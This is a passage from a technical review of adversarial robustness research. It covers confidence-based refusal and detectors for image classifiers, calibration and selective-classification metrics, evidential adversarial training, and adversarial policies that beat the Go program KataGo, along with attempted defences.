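The calibrated network was hard to attack, which makes its error rates less certain. On SVHN, the most successful single attack run produced an error of 23.6%, and the next best produced only 13.7%. When Stutz and colleagues combined seven attacks and 84 runs, keeping the most confident wrong answer for each image, the error rose to 39.1%. For standard adversarial training, the same procedure raised the error only from 52.1% to 56.0%.

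Part of the difficulty is that the target is nearly flat over most of the allowed region, so the gradient there gives an attack little guidance. A random starting point helps little because, with thousands of pixel values, at least one will almost certainly begin close to the limit, where the network has learned to be unsure. Stutz and colleagues found that starting from the unaltered image worked well. If a step fails to raise the wrong class's confidence, their attack undoes it and tries a smaller one. The attack needed up to 1,000 steps, compared with 200 for standard adversarial training.

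Even so, the attacks missed many errors, and some can be inferred from the table. A CIFAR-10 or SVHN image has 3,072 colour values. If none of them changes by more than 0.03, the L2 norm of the change is at most 0.03 × √3,072, or 1.66, which is within the L2 limit of 2. The L2 attacker could therefore have used every image that the L∞ attacks produced. Yet on CIFAR-10, the calibrated method's reported error is 68.4% under L∞ and only 52.2% under L2. Allowing for possible differences in the denominator, the true L2 error must be at least about 61%. On SVHN, it must be at least about 38%, rather than the reported 29.0%.

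Standard adversarial training has an error of 98.4% on CIFAR-10 under L2, so the calibrated method probably still beats it. But the true advantage is smaller than reported, and a better attack might reduce it further. The evaluation combined attacks within each norm, as *New CleverHans Feature* recommends, but not across norms.

### Confident answers about noise

Stutz and colleagues also tested distal adversarial examples, a term they take from Hein and others (2019). The attack starts from random noise instead of a real image and uses PGD to find the nearby image on which the network is most confident in some class. The result still looks like noise, so it has no correct label and the network should refuse it.

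| Network | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100.0% | 87.1% | 83.3% |
| Standard adversarial training | 100.0% | 86.3% | 75.0% |
| Calibrated method | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The figures are the shares of noise images that passed the threshold. Adversarial training hardly helped, and neither did training on several norms or TRADES, which let through 76.7% and 76.2% on CIFAR-10. This is unsurprising, because noise lies far from every training image, and the standard objective doesn't limit confidence there. The calibrated method never trained on noise either, so its zeros are good evidence that low confidence carries over to distant inputs. The two older detectors failed on altered photographs but let through at most 8.6% of the noise images, apparently because noise is much easier to recognise than a photograph with a small adversarial change.

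### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that any detector that works against changes of size ε can be turned into a classifier that is equally robust to changes of size ε/2. Detecting an attack is therefore not much easier than classifying the altered image correctly, although it seems as if it should be.

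Suppose a system classifies an unaltered image correctly, and either refuses or correctly classifies every version within 8/255 of it. This system can be used to build a new classifier that correctly classifies every version within 4/255 without refusing any. If the system accepts a version, the new classifier gives the system's answer. If the system refuses it, the new classifier searches all images within 4/255 of that version for one the system accepts, and gives the system's answer for that image. The search must succeed because the original image is within 4/255 and the system accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255 from the original, so the system's answer for it must be correct. The argument works for any distance measure. It mirrors a standard result that an error-correcting code able to detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

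The reverse also holds. A detector can use a classifier that is robust to changes of ε/2 and refuse any input that has a differently classified image within ε/2. If an altered image within ε of the original passes this test with a wrong answer, every image within ε/2 of the altered image gets the same wrong answer. One of those images lies halfway to the original, so the classifier was not robust on the original. The detector also refuses every unaltered image on which the classifier is not robust, so its clean accuracy is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy.

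Both constructions need a perfect search of the neighbourhood, which is far too slow for a deep network, so a practical detector might still be easier to build than a practical robust classifier. Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to gain robustness by using unlimited computation on each input. The evidence suggests that robustness is limited mainly by data, and the constructions need no extra training data. A claim of 90% accuracy with detection at 8/255 should therefore be as surprising as a claim of 90% accuracy without detection at 4/255. The best CIFAR-10 classifier of the time, trained without extra data, reached about 79% at 4/255.

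Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. The claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed, and other researchers later broke many of these detectors completely. Detectors with mathematical guarantees fit the theory much better. One certified CIFAR-10 detector's error was within three percentage points of the error the construction predicts from the best certified classifier.

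Limits on classifiers carry over to detectors too. In the constructed problem of Tsipras and colleagues, no classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have more than 19% robust accuracy against changes of 0.06. It follows that no detector with 99% clean accuracy can do better than 19% against changes of 0.12. (Tramèr's text halves the budget here instead of doubling it, which appears to be a slip.)

The same test gives mixed results for the calibrated method. On CIFAR-10, an error of 68.4% at 0.03 implies a classifier with at most about 32% accuracy at 0.015. That is believable, and much worse than the 79% that existing classifiers achieved at 4/255, or 0.016. The MNIST results are harder to believe. An error of 1.8% under L1 changes of up to 18 implies a classifier with about 97% accuracy under changes of up to 9. A digit network trained specifically against L1 changes had kept only 70% accuracy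 at a limit of 10, and the calibrated network had never trained on L1 changes. Together with the inconsistent L2 results, this suggests, but does not prove, that the attacks missed many errors on MNIST too.

### Detectors with certificates

A certificate avoids the problem of weak attacks because it covers every possible attack within a budget. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), who are not the group behind TRADES, built detectors on this principle in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*. Their method uses the network's Lipschitz constant L, which is the most its outputs can change per unit of change in the input, and the margin q, which is the gap between its two highest outputs.

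Suppose an attacker alters an image x by an L2 norm of at most ε and changes the network's answer. The correct class led by q(x) before the change, and the wrong class leads by q(x̂) afterwards, so the gap between the two classes has moved by at least q(x) + q(x̂). A change in the outputs of length d can move the gap between any two of them by at most √2·d, and d is at most Lε. Therefore

q(x̂) ≤ √2·L·ε − q(x)

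The detector does not know q(x), but q(x) cannot be negative, so refusing every input with a margin of √2·L·ε or less catches every successful attack within the budget. With L = 1 and ε = 0.1, the cutoff is about 0.14. Wu and colleagues had hoped that adversarial training would make wrong answers less confident. Here the bound guarantees this for attacks within the budget, though it limits the margin and not the softmax probability.

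On a CIFAR-10 network designed to have L = 1, the detector refused 10.5% of unaltered images at an L2 budget of 0.1, 31.5% at 0.3, 58.5% at 0.5 and 95.0% at 1.0. Refusal based on the network's own certified radius rejected more of them, with 22.0% at 0.1 and 86.0% at 0.5. Both methods refuse images whose margin is too small for the budget, so the detector's lower refusal rate presumably comes from a tighter constant.

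Nobody can compute a useful value of L for most networks, so Zhang and colleagues estimate it separately for each input by running a ten-step attack and measuring how much the margin falls. They then compare the sum of the margins before and after the attack with a cutoff based on the estimate. In the simpler of their two detectors, the attack stays within ε, so the cutoff equals the margin before the attack minus the margin after it. This detector therefore refuses an input exactly when the margin after the attack is zero or negative, which means the attack has changed the network's answer or produced a tie.

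This is close to Tramèr's second construction, with a quick attack in place of the perfect search. The test makes sense because an altered image has the original nearby, with a different label. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, the detector caught every attack in the main tests, but it also refused 29.5% of unaltered images at a budget of 0.1 and 92.7% at 0.5. It refused so many because small attacks easily change an ordinary network's answers.

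The guarantee is also weaker when L is unknown. Zhang and colleagues count a detection as certified if the local estimate is at least as large as the theorem requires for that image. In an experiment on this network, between 63% and 83% of successful attacks met that condition. But checking it requires the original image, which a defender does not have, so the defender could not tell which of a deployed system's refusals were certified.

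The evaluation also included an attacker who knows about the detector and looks for the wrong answer with the largest possible margin. No such attack got past the detector on CIFAR-10, and at most 2.8% did on ImageNet. But the attack did not directly target the ten-step search. An image would pass the detector, whatever its margin, if that search failed to lead back from the wrong answer.

Adversarial training considerably reduces the share of unaltered images refused. When set to detect attacks with L2 changes of up to 0.5, the second detector, which gives similar results to the first, refused 32.2% of unaltered images with a network trained against changes of that size, compared with 93.6% without adversarial training. It still caught at least 99% of attacks. The unaltered images it still refuses are largely those on which the network is not robust, so the errors that remain after adversarial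 training become refusals of ordinary images. Zhang and colleagues suggest sending refused images to human reviewers, or having a self-driving car make a safe stop. With about a third of ordinary images refused, a moderation team might manage the reviews, but a car would stop too often to be practical.

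## Confident errors in current adversarially trained classifiers

Refusing uncertain inputs only works if a network is less confident when it is wrong, and adversarially trained networks do better at this than ordinary ones. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 robust networks from RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same architectures on unaltered images, under PGD, and under Square Attack, the random search that AutoAttack also includes. Some of the robust networks had extra training data and none of the ordinary ones did, so the training method may not explain every difference.

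On CIFAR-10, the ordinary networks were highly confident in almost all their answers, right or wrong. Under PGD, they were on average more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. The robust networks were less confident overall, and their confidence could still help separate right answers from wrong ones under PGD.

### Calibration error

A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of its answers at 80% confidence are correct. Expected calibration error measures how far a network is from this. It sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

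ECE = Σₛ (nₛ/n) · |accuracyₛ − confidenceₛ|

Here n is the number of answers and nₛ is the number in group s. Suppose a network gives 50 answers at 95% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and gives another 50 at 65% confidence and gets 60% right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05, so the calibration error is 0.10.

Grabinski and colleagues report these averages for CIFAR-10:

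| Images | Ordinary networks | Robust networks |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| PGD | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Square Attack | 0.66 | 0.21 |

The direction of the difference is clear, but its size is hard to trust. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are right about 95% of the time on unaltered images. If they are nearly always close to 100% confident, the average gap between their confidence and accuracy can be only a few points, not the 67 in the table. The table may use a different version of the measure.

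Calibration error also has limits as a measure under attack. Grabinski and colleagues warn that it is hard to interpret when accuracy is below 50%. If a network gets everything wrong, its calibration error equals its average confidence, so it can score well by having low confidence in every answer. Good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful threshold either. A network that is right half the time and always 50% confident has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence can't help decide which answers to accept. *CalCErt* (2026), a paper on medical images, points out that an attack can also damage calibration without changing any answers.

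Robust networks' confidence was hardly better than ordinary networks' at indicating errors caused by Square Attack. Grabinski and colleagues concluded that robust networks had overfitted to the gradient-based attacks used in training. Another explanation is that Square Attack stops once the network's prediction changes, which tends to leave the image just past the decision boundary, where even an ordinary network has low confidence. The ordinary networks also classified more of these images correctly than the robust ones did, which suggests the attack was mild. The experiment therefore doesn't show how reliable a robust network's confidence would be under a strong attack of an unfamiliar kind.

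### Risk, coverage and the AUGRC score

Selective classification needs a measure of how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Coverage is the share of inputs that a network answers rather than refuses. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage and should lower the error rate among the answered inputs.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, distinguish two kinds of risk. Selective risk is the share of answered inputs that the network gets wrong. Generalised risk is the share of all inputs, including refused ones, that it answers wrongly. If a network answers 400 of 1,000 images and gets 20 wrong, its selective risk is 5% and its generalised risk is 2%.

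Their summary score, AUGRC, is the average generalised risk as coverage runs from 0% to 100%. It equals the probability that, of two randomly chosen inputs, the first is an error and the network is more confident in it than in the second. The second input can be another error or a correct answer, so

AUGRC = ½e² + e(1 − e)(1 − A)

where e is the share of errors without a threshold and A is the probability that the network is more confident in a random right answer than in a random wrong one. A is also known as the AUROC. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. Lower AUGRC scores are better.

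Under attack, the first term usually dominates. If half the answers are wrong, even a perfect ranking gives an AUGRC of 12.5%. The score can therefore improve when a network makes fewer errors, even if its ranking gets worse.

AUGRC also gives little extra weight to the most confident errors. An error at the top of the confidence ranking adds only twice as much to the score as one in the middle. Traub and colleagues designed it this way because an older score, which averages selective risk, can depend too heavily on a few confident failures. AUGRC is therefore a fairer summary across all thresholds, but a less sensitive test for high-confidence adversarial examples.

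### Six training methods compared

A benchmark published in July 2026 applied these measures to six established forms of adversarial training:

- the MIT method
- TRADES
- each of these two with weight perturbation, which also trains the network to withstand small harmful changes to its own parameters
- IKL-AT, which resembles TRADES but uses a different measure of how far two outputs differ
- TRADES-EMFF, which adds an estimate of uncertainty based on several internal features

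Every method in the benchmark was used to train the same two architectures, with four schemes for varying the training images and three random seeds. The schemes included a basic one that makes simple changes and AugMix, which blends several altered copies of an image. The main attack was AutoAttack with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The table shows the results for the larger network on CIFAR-10 with the basic scheme.

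| Training | Robust accuracy | AUROC under attack | AUGRC under attack | AUGRC on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT method | 51.6% | 97.5% | 12.3% | 2.8% |
| MIT method with weight perturbation | 53.6% | 96.6% | 11.6% | 3.0% |
| TRADES | 52.9% | 93.0% | 12.8% | 3.8% |
| TRADES with weight perturbation | 55.9% | 93.9% | 11.3% | 3.6% |
| IKL-AT | 56.2% | 93.2% | 11.3% | 3.5% |
| TRADES-EMFF | 50.4% | 93.2% | 14.0% | 3.7% |

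Confidence was a less reliable guide to which answers were right in the two most robust networks than in the MIT network. Under attack, IKL-AT was more confident in a randomly chosen wrong answer than in a randomly chosen right one 6.8% of the time, compared with 2.5% for the MIT network.

Under attack, these two networks have the lowest (best) AUGRC scores of the six, because making fewer errors more than made up for their poorer ranking. The developers describe these scores as weak, which contradicts their own figures.

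The conflict is clearer when attacked and unaltered images count equally. Averaged over all four training schemes, IKL-AT was more accurate than the MIT method (69.9% against 68.1%) but had a slightly worse AUGRC (8.0% against 7.8%). Its AUGRC was worse only on the unaltered images, at 4.2% against 3.2%. On the attacked images it was better, at 11.8% against 12.5%.

These results are compatible with the 2022 comparison. Adversarially trained networks can have more useful confidence than ordinary ones, but further gains in robust accuracy worsen the ranking of errors.

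### What a 5% error limit costs

For three of the established methods, trained with AugMix, the developers also reported how many attacked images each network could answer with its risk held at 5%. The last column is an estimate based on the coverage and the average robust accuracy.

| Training | Robust accuracy without a threshold | Coverage at 5% risk | Right answers refused |
|---|---|---|---|
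| TRADES with weight perturbation | 52.4% | 26% | about 53% |
| IKL-AT | 55.4% | 23% | about 61% |
| TRADES-EMFF | 49.9% | 18% | about 66% |

IKL-AT could classify 230 of 1,000 attacked images, with about 12 errors. It would reject the other 770, including about 335 that it would have classified correctly. IKL-AT was the most robust of the three, but TRADES with weight perturbation would reject fewer images.

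This reading assumes that the limit applies to selective risk, which is how Traub and colleagues use such limits. A 5% limit on generalised risk would allow 50 errors among the 230 answers, or 22%. IKL-AT's AUGRC makes so many errors very unlikely, because the network would have to make 50 errors in its 230 most confident answers and then almost none in the next third of the images.

Even these coverage figures are optimistic, because the threshold was set to give 5% risk on the attacked images themselves. A developer usually sets the threshold on ordinary images, before knowing which attacks will come. Classifiers make fewer errors on ordinary images, so the threshold that keeps risk at 5% there would probably be lower, and more than 5% of the accepted answers would be wrong under attack.

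### Evidential adversarial training

The benchmark's developers proposed a seventh method, evidential adversarial training, in which the network outputs an amount of evidence for each class instead of a logit. Adding 1 to the evidence for class c gives α꜀. The α values define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible lists of class probabilities. The predicted probability of class c is α꜀/S, where S is the sum of the α values.

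With ten classes and no evidence, every α is 1 and every class gets 10%. If the network outputs 90 units of evidence for "dog" and none for anything else, "dog" gets 91/100, or 91%. Multiplying every α by ten leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises S from 100 to 1,000, meaning the estimate rests on more evidence. The variance of any class probability is at most 1/(4(S + 1)), so a larger S puts a tighter limit on uncertainty about the probabilities themselves.

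The training loss has the same two-part structure as TRADES:

loss = L(α, y) + β · D(log α, log α′)

The first term rewards evidence for the correct label y on the unaltered image. The second penalises the difference between the unaltered image's α and the altered image's α′, as measured by D, which comes from IKL-AT. During training, PGD searches for the altered image that makes this term largest.

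Comparing logarithms limits the relative change in each class probability. If no log α moves by more than ρ, no probability can change by more than a factor of e^(2ρ). With ρ = 0.1, that factor is 1.22, so a probability of 90% cannot fall below 74% and one of 5% cannot rise above 6.1%. A perturbation could then change the decision to accept or refuse an input only if the input was already near the threshold. This holds only if the bound ρ applies to every allowed perturbation, but training checks only those that PGD finds.

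On CIFAR-10, the new method had the best overall results. The table averages unaltered and attacked images over all four training schemes.

| Training | Accuracy | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| MIT method | 68.1% | 7.8% |
| TRADES with weight perturbation | 70.3% | 7.7% |
| IKL-AT | 69.9% | 8.0% |
| Evidential | 71.8% | 6.5% |

Little of the gain over IKL-AT came from robust accuracy. With the basic scheme, the evidential network had slightly lower robust accuracy than IKL-AT (55.4% versus 56.2%), but its clean accuracy was three points higher and it ranked its errors better.

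The evidential loss and weight perturbation both contributed to the improvement. With AugMix, replacing the evidential loss with ordinary cross-entropy raised AUGRC from 6.7% to 7.9%. Removing weight perturbation raised it to 8.2%.

The method did worse than IKL-AT on CIFAR-100 with the basic scheme, where IKL-AT had a higher robust accuracy (30.8% against 27.8%) and a better AUGRC under attack (24.6% against 26.3%). On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, evidential training improved AUGRC under attack only from 33.9% to 33.2% with one scheme and from 34.4% to 33.4% with another.

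*Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* tested Dirichlet-based networks under attack and found that their uncertainty estimates did not reliably identify wrong answers or adversarial examples. Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Quantification via Conflict-Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, also describe evidential networks as particularly prone to overconfident errors on adversarial inputs. They propose running several altered versions of each input through the network and treating disagreement between the results as a sign of uncertainty. Evidential adversarial training might avoid the problem because it trains against an attack on the evidence, but it still needs testing against an attacker who looks for the wrong class with the most evidence.

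### None of the attacks maximised confidence

The benchmark used AutoAttack and PGD with 20 and 100 steps. Neither searches for the most confident wrong answer, as the maximum-confidence attack does.

The benchmark's results depended on the choice of attack. With Cutout, which hides a patch of each training image, all six established methods had AUGRC scores 1.9 to 3.3 percentage points worse under 100-step PGD than under AutoAttack. Yet AutoAttack is normally the stronger attack, and IKL-AT's average accuracy over unaltered and attacked images was about two points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. PGD therefore caused fewer errors, but the network's confidence was a poorer guide to them.

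For the MIT method, AUGRC was 12.2% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under PGD. If PGD caused no more errors than AutoAttack, the AUGRC formula implies that under PGD the network was more confident in a random wrong answer than in a random right one at least 16% of the time. Under AutoAttack, this happened 3% of the time.

The most likely reason is that PGD alters every image and keeps raising the loss after the network's answer has changed. This can make wrong answers more confident and the remaining right answers less confident. AutoAttack's standard software outputs the original image if all four attacks fail, so right answers keep their usual confidence. The high AUROC figures under AutoAttack may therefore come from comparing altered images that the network got wrong with unaltered images that it got right.

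The advantage of evidential training was also smaller under PGD than under AutoAttack. Under PGD, when all methods used the same uncertainty score, evidential training had an AUGRC of 13.1% with Cutout and 13.2% with AugMix, compared with 13.4% and 13.3% for TRADES with weight perturbation. Under AutoAttack, the gaps were 0.8 points with Cutout and 2.3 points with AugMix, although the evidential network used a different uncertainty score in that test.

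A maximum-confidence attack would probably further reduce coverage at 5% risk, since an attacker could use the same budget to move errors higher up the ranking. These results don't show how large that reduction would be.

Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, are more optimistic about attacks that target uncertainty directly. They measure a network's uncertainty with entropy, −Σ p꜀ log p꜀, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. For each image, they search for the allowed perturbations that minimize and maximize the entropy, and they call the range between these two entropy values the uncertainty span. When the span is narrow, an attacker is less able to make the network overconfident or to overload human reviewers with inputs the network rejects.

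They argue that adversarial training narrows this span because it makes the network's probabilities less extreme to begin with, and they support this with tests of RobustBench models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This is good evidence that an attacker has less control over a robust network's uncertainty than over an ordinary one's.

A confidence threshold may not separate right answers from wrong ones even when an attacker can change a robust network's confidence only slightly. Suppose the attacker can change it by at most ten points, and the network is usually 65% confident when right and 55% when wrong. The attacker can then raise the network's confidence in its wrong answers to 65%. Searching for the lowest entropy also doesn't require a wrong answer, because on an image that the network classifies correctly, the easiest way to lower entropy is often to make the correct class even more likely.

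### Confidence from the background

Some training methods deliberately encourage high confidence in the correct class. Inverse adversarial training perturbs an image to lower the loss instead of raising it, which makes the network more confident in the correct class. The network then learns to give a similar output on the ordinary adversarial image. Its output on the loss-lowering image is meant to be a better target than its output on the original image, which it may misclassify.

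In June 2026, *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* reported a problem with these targets. It used heat maps to estimate which parts of an image influenced the network's answer. As the inverse perturbations grew stronger, the influential areas overlapped the background more, and this shift was larger in networks trained with the inverse method than in those trained with standard adversarial training. A network might therefore become more confident that an image shows a boat because of the water around it. If so, it could make a confident error when another object appears on water, even without an attack.

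Some background information is useful, so removing all of it is not a good solution. Masking the backgrounds of 50 images from each ImageNet class sharply reduced accuracy for some classes but barely changed or even improved it for others.

Their remedy is to subtract part of the background's effect from the confident target. If z is the list of logits for the inverse image and z_B the list for its background alone, the new target is

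z* = z − w · z_B, with w = (1 − g)/2

A small separate network estimates the score g for each image, from −1 for a harmful background to 1 for a helpful one. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 8 on the whole image and 3 on the background alone. The target logit is then 8 if g is 1, 6.5 if g is 0 and 5 if g is −1.

On CIFAR-10, this method reached 54.6% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 85.9% clean accuracy. The earlier inverse method reached 52.2% and 82.9%, and a version that always subtracted the whole background effect reached 53.1% and 84.0%. On ImageNet at a budget of 4/255, its robust accuracy was 42.9%, compared with 40.2% for the earlier inverse method and 41.7% for full subtraction.

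The method's background scoring is less convincing than these gains. To train the small network, the researchers replaced the object in each image with noise and compared the probability of the correct class before and after. If the whole image gave the higher probability, the formula returned a value close to 1, which they interpret as meaning the background was helpful or neutral. But if a photo shows a cow on a beach, the classifier may assign "cow" a probability of 60% for the whole image and 1% for the beach alone. The beach then counts as helpful, although it probably makes the cow harder to recognise. The formula also reduces almost every comparison to 1 or −1, whether the difference in probability is large or small.

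The method may therefore improve accuracy for reasons other than correctly separating helpful from harmful backgrounds. Its main tests measured accuracy under attack and how well robustness carried over to new images, not how the network ranked its errors. The method raised confidence in the correct class in a few example pictures, including from 64.7% to 75.8% for a sewing machine. Higher confidence in the correct class helps a system that refuses uncertain inputs only if confidence in wrong answers doesn't rise by as much.

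## Go programs trained against their attackers

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. An attacker playing against a Go program must make legal moves like any other opponent. The attacker has no perturbation budget, and the attack succeeds if it wins the game.

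### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo, which David Wu first released in 2019, was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers began to attack it. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the chance of winning.

KataGo then searches ahead by building a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. To decide where to add the next one, it walks down the tree from the current position. At each of its own turns on the way, it picks the move with the highest value of

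V(c) + α · π(c) · √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c))

Here x is the position before the move and c the position after it. V(c) is the estimated chance of winning, averaged over the positions searched from c onward, and π(c) is the probability the network gives the move. S is the number of positions searched from a given position onward, and α sets how much the search explores. On the opponent's turns, the search uses a similar formula to pick the move that looks worst for KataGo. Each walk counts as one visit, and KataGo favours the move with the most visits.

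Search can correct the network's mistakes, but the network also influences which moves the search examines. Suppose α is 1 and KataGo has used 3,900 of 4,096 visits on a move the network gave a probability of 90%. The second term for that move is 0.9 × 64/3,901, or 0.015. For an untried move with a probability of 0.01%, it is 0.0001 × 64, or 0.006. Unless the untried move starts with a higher estimated value, the search will keep skipping it, even if it is the only move that saves the game.

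KataGo learns by playing against itself. Training adjusts its network's move probabilities to match the search's choices and its win estimate to match the games' results. If neither side plays into a certain kind of position, the network gets little training in evaluating it.

### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

An adversarial policy is a player trained to make one opponent fail, whether or not it plays well in general. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained such players against KataGo. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its parameters. They had the attacker, a small, randomly initialised network, play against a frozen copy of KataGo, and trained it only on its own moves. When the attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

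A random player would lose every game to the full KataGo, so Wang and colleagues first trained their attacker against weak versions saved early in KataGo's training. They moved on to a stronger version each time the attacker won more than half its games, then gradually increased the strongest version's search to 131,072 visits per move.

Their first attacker induced KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer rules. It won 99.9% of games after training with 0.13% of KataGo's computing. Wang and colleagues then blocked KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and this attacker lost all 1,000 games. They trained a second attacker against the patched program. It also beat KataGo without the patch:

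| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that, at 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Only 50 games were played at that level, so the attacker's true win rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, but search alone is not a practical defence.

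The second attacker used about 14% as much computing as KataGo and loses to human amateurs, so it wins by exploiting a specific weakness rather than by being a stronger player.

### A ring of stones and a 99% chance of winning

The attacker first builds a small group, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of its own stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, notes that KataGo has many chances to save the ring but does not take them. The attacker eventually captures the whole ring, which decides the game.

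For most of such a game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often collapsed just one move before the capture. The attacker's estimates changed more slowly and were less extreme.

These positions resemble high-confidence adversarial examples, since the attacker sets them up on purpose and KataGo confidently misjudges them. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker to win, not to raise KataGo's confidence. But the misplaced confidence helps the attacker win, because a program that recognised the danger could save its stones.

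Unlike an adversarial image, a Go position has no original with a known label to measure its distance from, and KataGo's own moves build half of it. The label a classifier gives an adversarial image is wrong, but KataGo's estimate of 99% may be correct while it can still save the ring. In that case, the mistake lies in the moves it goes on to play. The estimate is clearly false only once the ring is beyond saving. Wang and colleagues compared the estimates with the final result of each game, which doesn't separate these two kinds of failure.

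People can use the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap, a head start with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. The attacking program loses to amateurs and would be expected to lose every game against a superhuman program, but it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, without any training against them.

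### Three defences

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) expected Go to be a good setting for building a robust program because Go programs play far better than people and attackers have a limited choice of moves. Strength and robustness also need not conflict, since a perfect player would have both.

They tested three defences. In the table, the old attack is Wang and colleagues' second attacker, and the new attack is one trained against the defended network. Computing time is in days on a single Nvidia V100 processor and includes training the earlier networks that each network started from.

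| Network | Its computing | Old attack wins | New attack wins | New attacker's computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 21,681 | 97% at 4,096 visits | – | – |
| Hand-built positions, May 2023 | 25,888 | 0% at 32 visits | 47% at 4,096 | 3,378 |
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | 33,482 | 0% | 65% at 4,096, 27% at 65,536 | 4,476 |
| Hand-built positions, May 2024 | 41,511 | – | 75% at 4,096, 56% at 65,536 | 3,671 |
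| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 28,296 | a few per cent at most | 59% at 4,096, 42% at 65,536 | 7,337 |
| Vision transformer | 563 | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 | 2,632 |

KataGo's developers introduced the first defence in December 2022. KataGo kept training against itself, but 0.08% of its games started from hand-written positions containing a ring under attack. The share grew to a few tenths of a per cent as online players found more such positions. In February 2024 Wu added positions from the newer attacks, and Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which builds a larger, oblong ring. It won 56% of games at 65,536 visits, up from 27% for the previous attacker. The defence had not necessarily become worse, because the two networks faced different attackers, and the later attacker might have beaten the earlier network even more often.

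Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use a ring. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, using 6% of the network's computing. It did less well when KataGo searched more. The attacker sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but the rules forbid that move because it would repeat an earlier position, so one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves.

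The second defence alternated between training KataGo and training the attacker for nine rounds, starting from the 2022 network and the old attacker. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. Tseng and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved network. With 256 visits, each new network soon won more than 95% of games against the attacker it had trained against, and it also beat earlier attackers. But the final attacker won 59% of games against the final network at 4,096 visits.

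This defence also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. The final network lost 66% of its games against the 2022 network it started from when both used 4,096 visits. A perfect player would not face this trade-off between resisting attacks and playing ordinary games well.

The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts directly. Wu had suggested that a convolutional network might learn a local method of judging whether a group will survive, and that this method fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues trained the transformer without adversarial training, and estimate that it plays at the level of top professionals with 32,768 visits. The old attack won 2.5% of games against it, but won 78% after further training. That training took about 400 processor-days,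 less than the 563 used to train the transformer. Convolution is therefore not the only cause of the weakness, although a much larger transformer might still avoid it.

### Why blocking one ring leaves the others

All these successful attacks except the one with the two stones capture a ring. They differ in the size and position of the ring, the surrounding stones and the shape of the group inside it. Tseng and colleagues say that these differences are subtle to people and hardly affect how hard the attacks are to defend against. Once a person understands the danger, they can recognise it in every variant, but the networks seem to learn each one more or less separately. Many combinations are possible, and the attacker needs only one that the defender has not covered.

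Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, so that a ring was complete in one and open in the other. The activations differed strongly in a few channels of one layer. Adversarial training changed the activations in those channels in much the same way as opening the ring did. That change was enough to defeat the old attacker, but it did not give the network a general rule for rings.

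The amount of training needed to find each attack also helps explain the result. In Go, the inner maximisation of the MIT group's min-max objective requires training a whole opponent, so Tseng and colleagues could repeat it only nine times.

### The case for more rounds and more varied attackers

Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might still produce a robust program. In their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the program to resist them, so a faster way to find attacks would allow many more rounds. Each attacker also started from the previous one, and once it found a kind of ring that worked, little in its training pushed it towards other kinds. They suggest training with a population of different strategies, which might give broader protection, much as training on several norms did for image classifiers.

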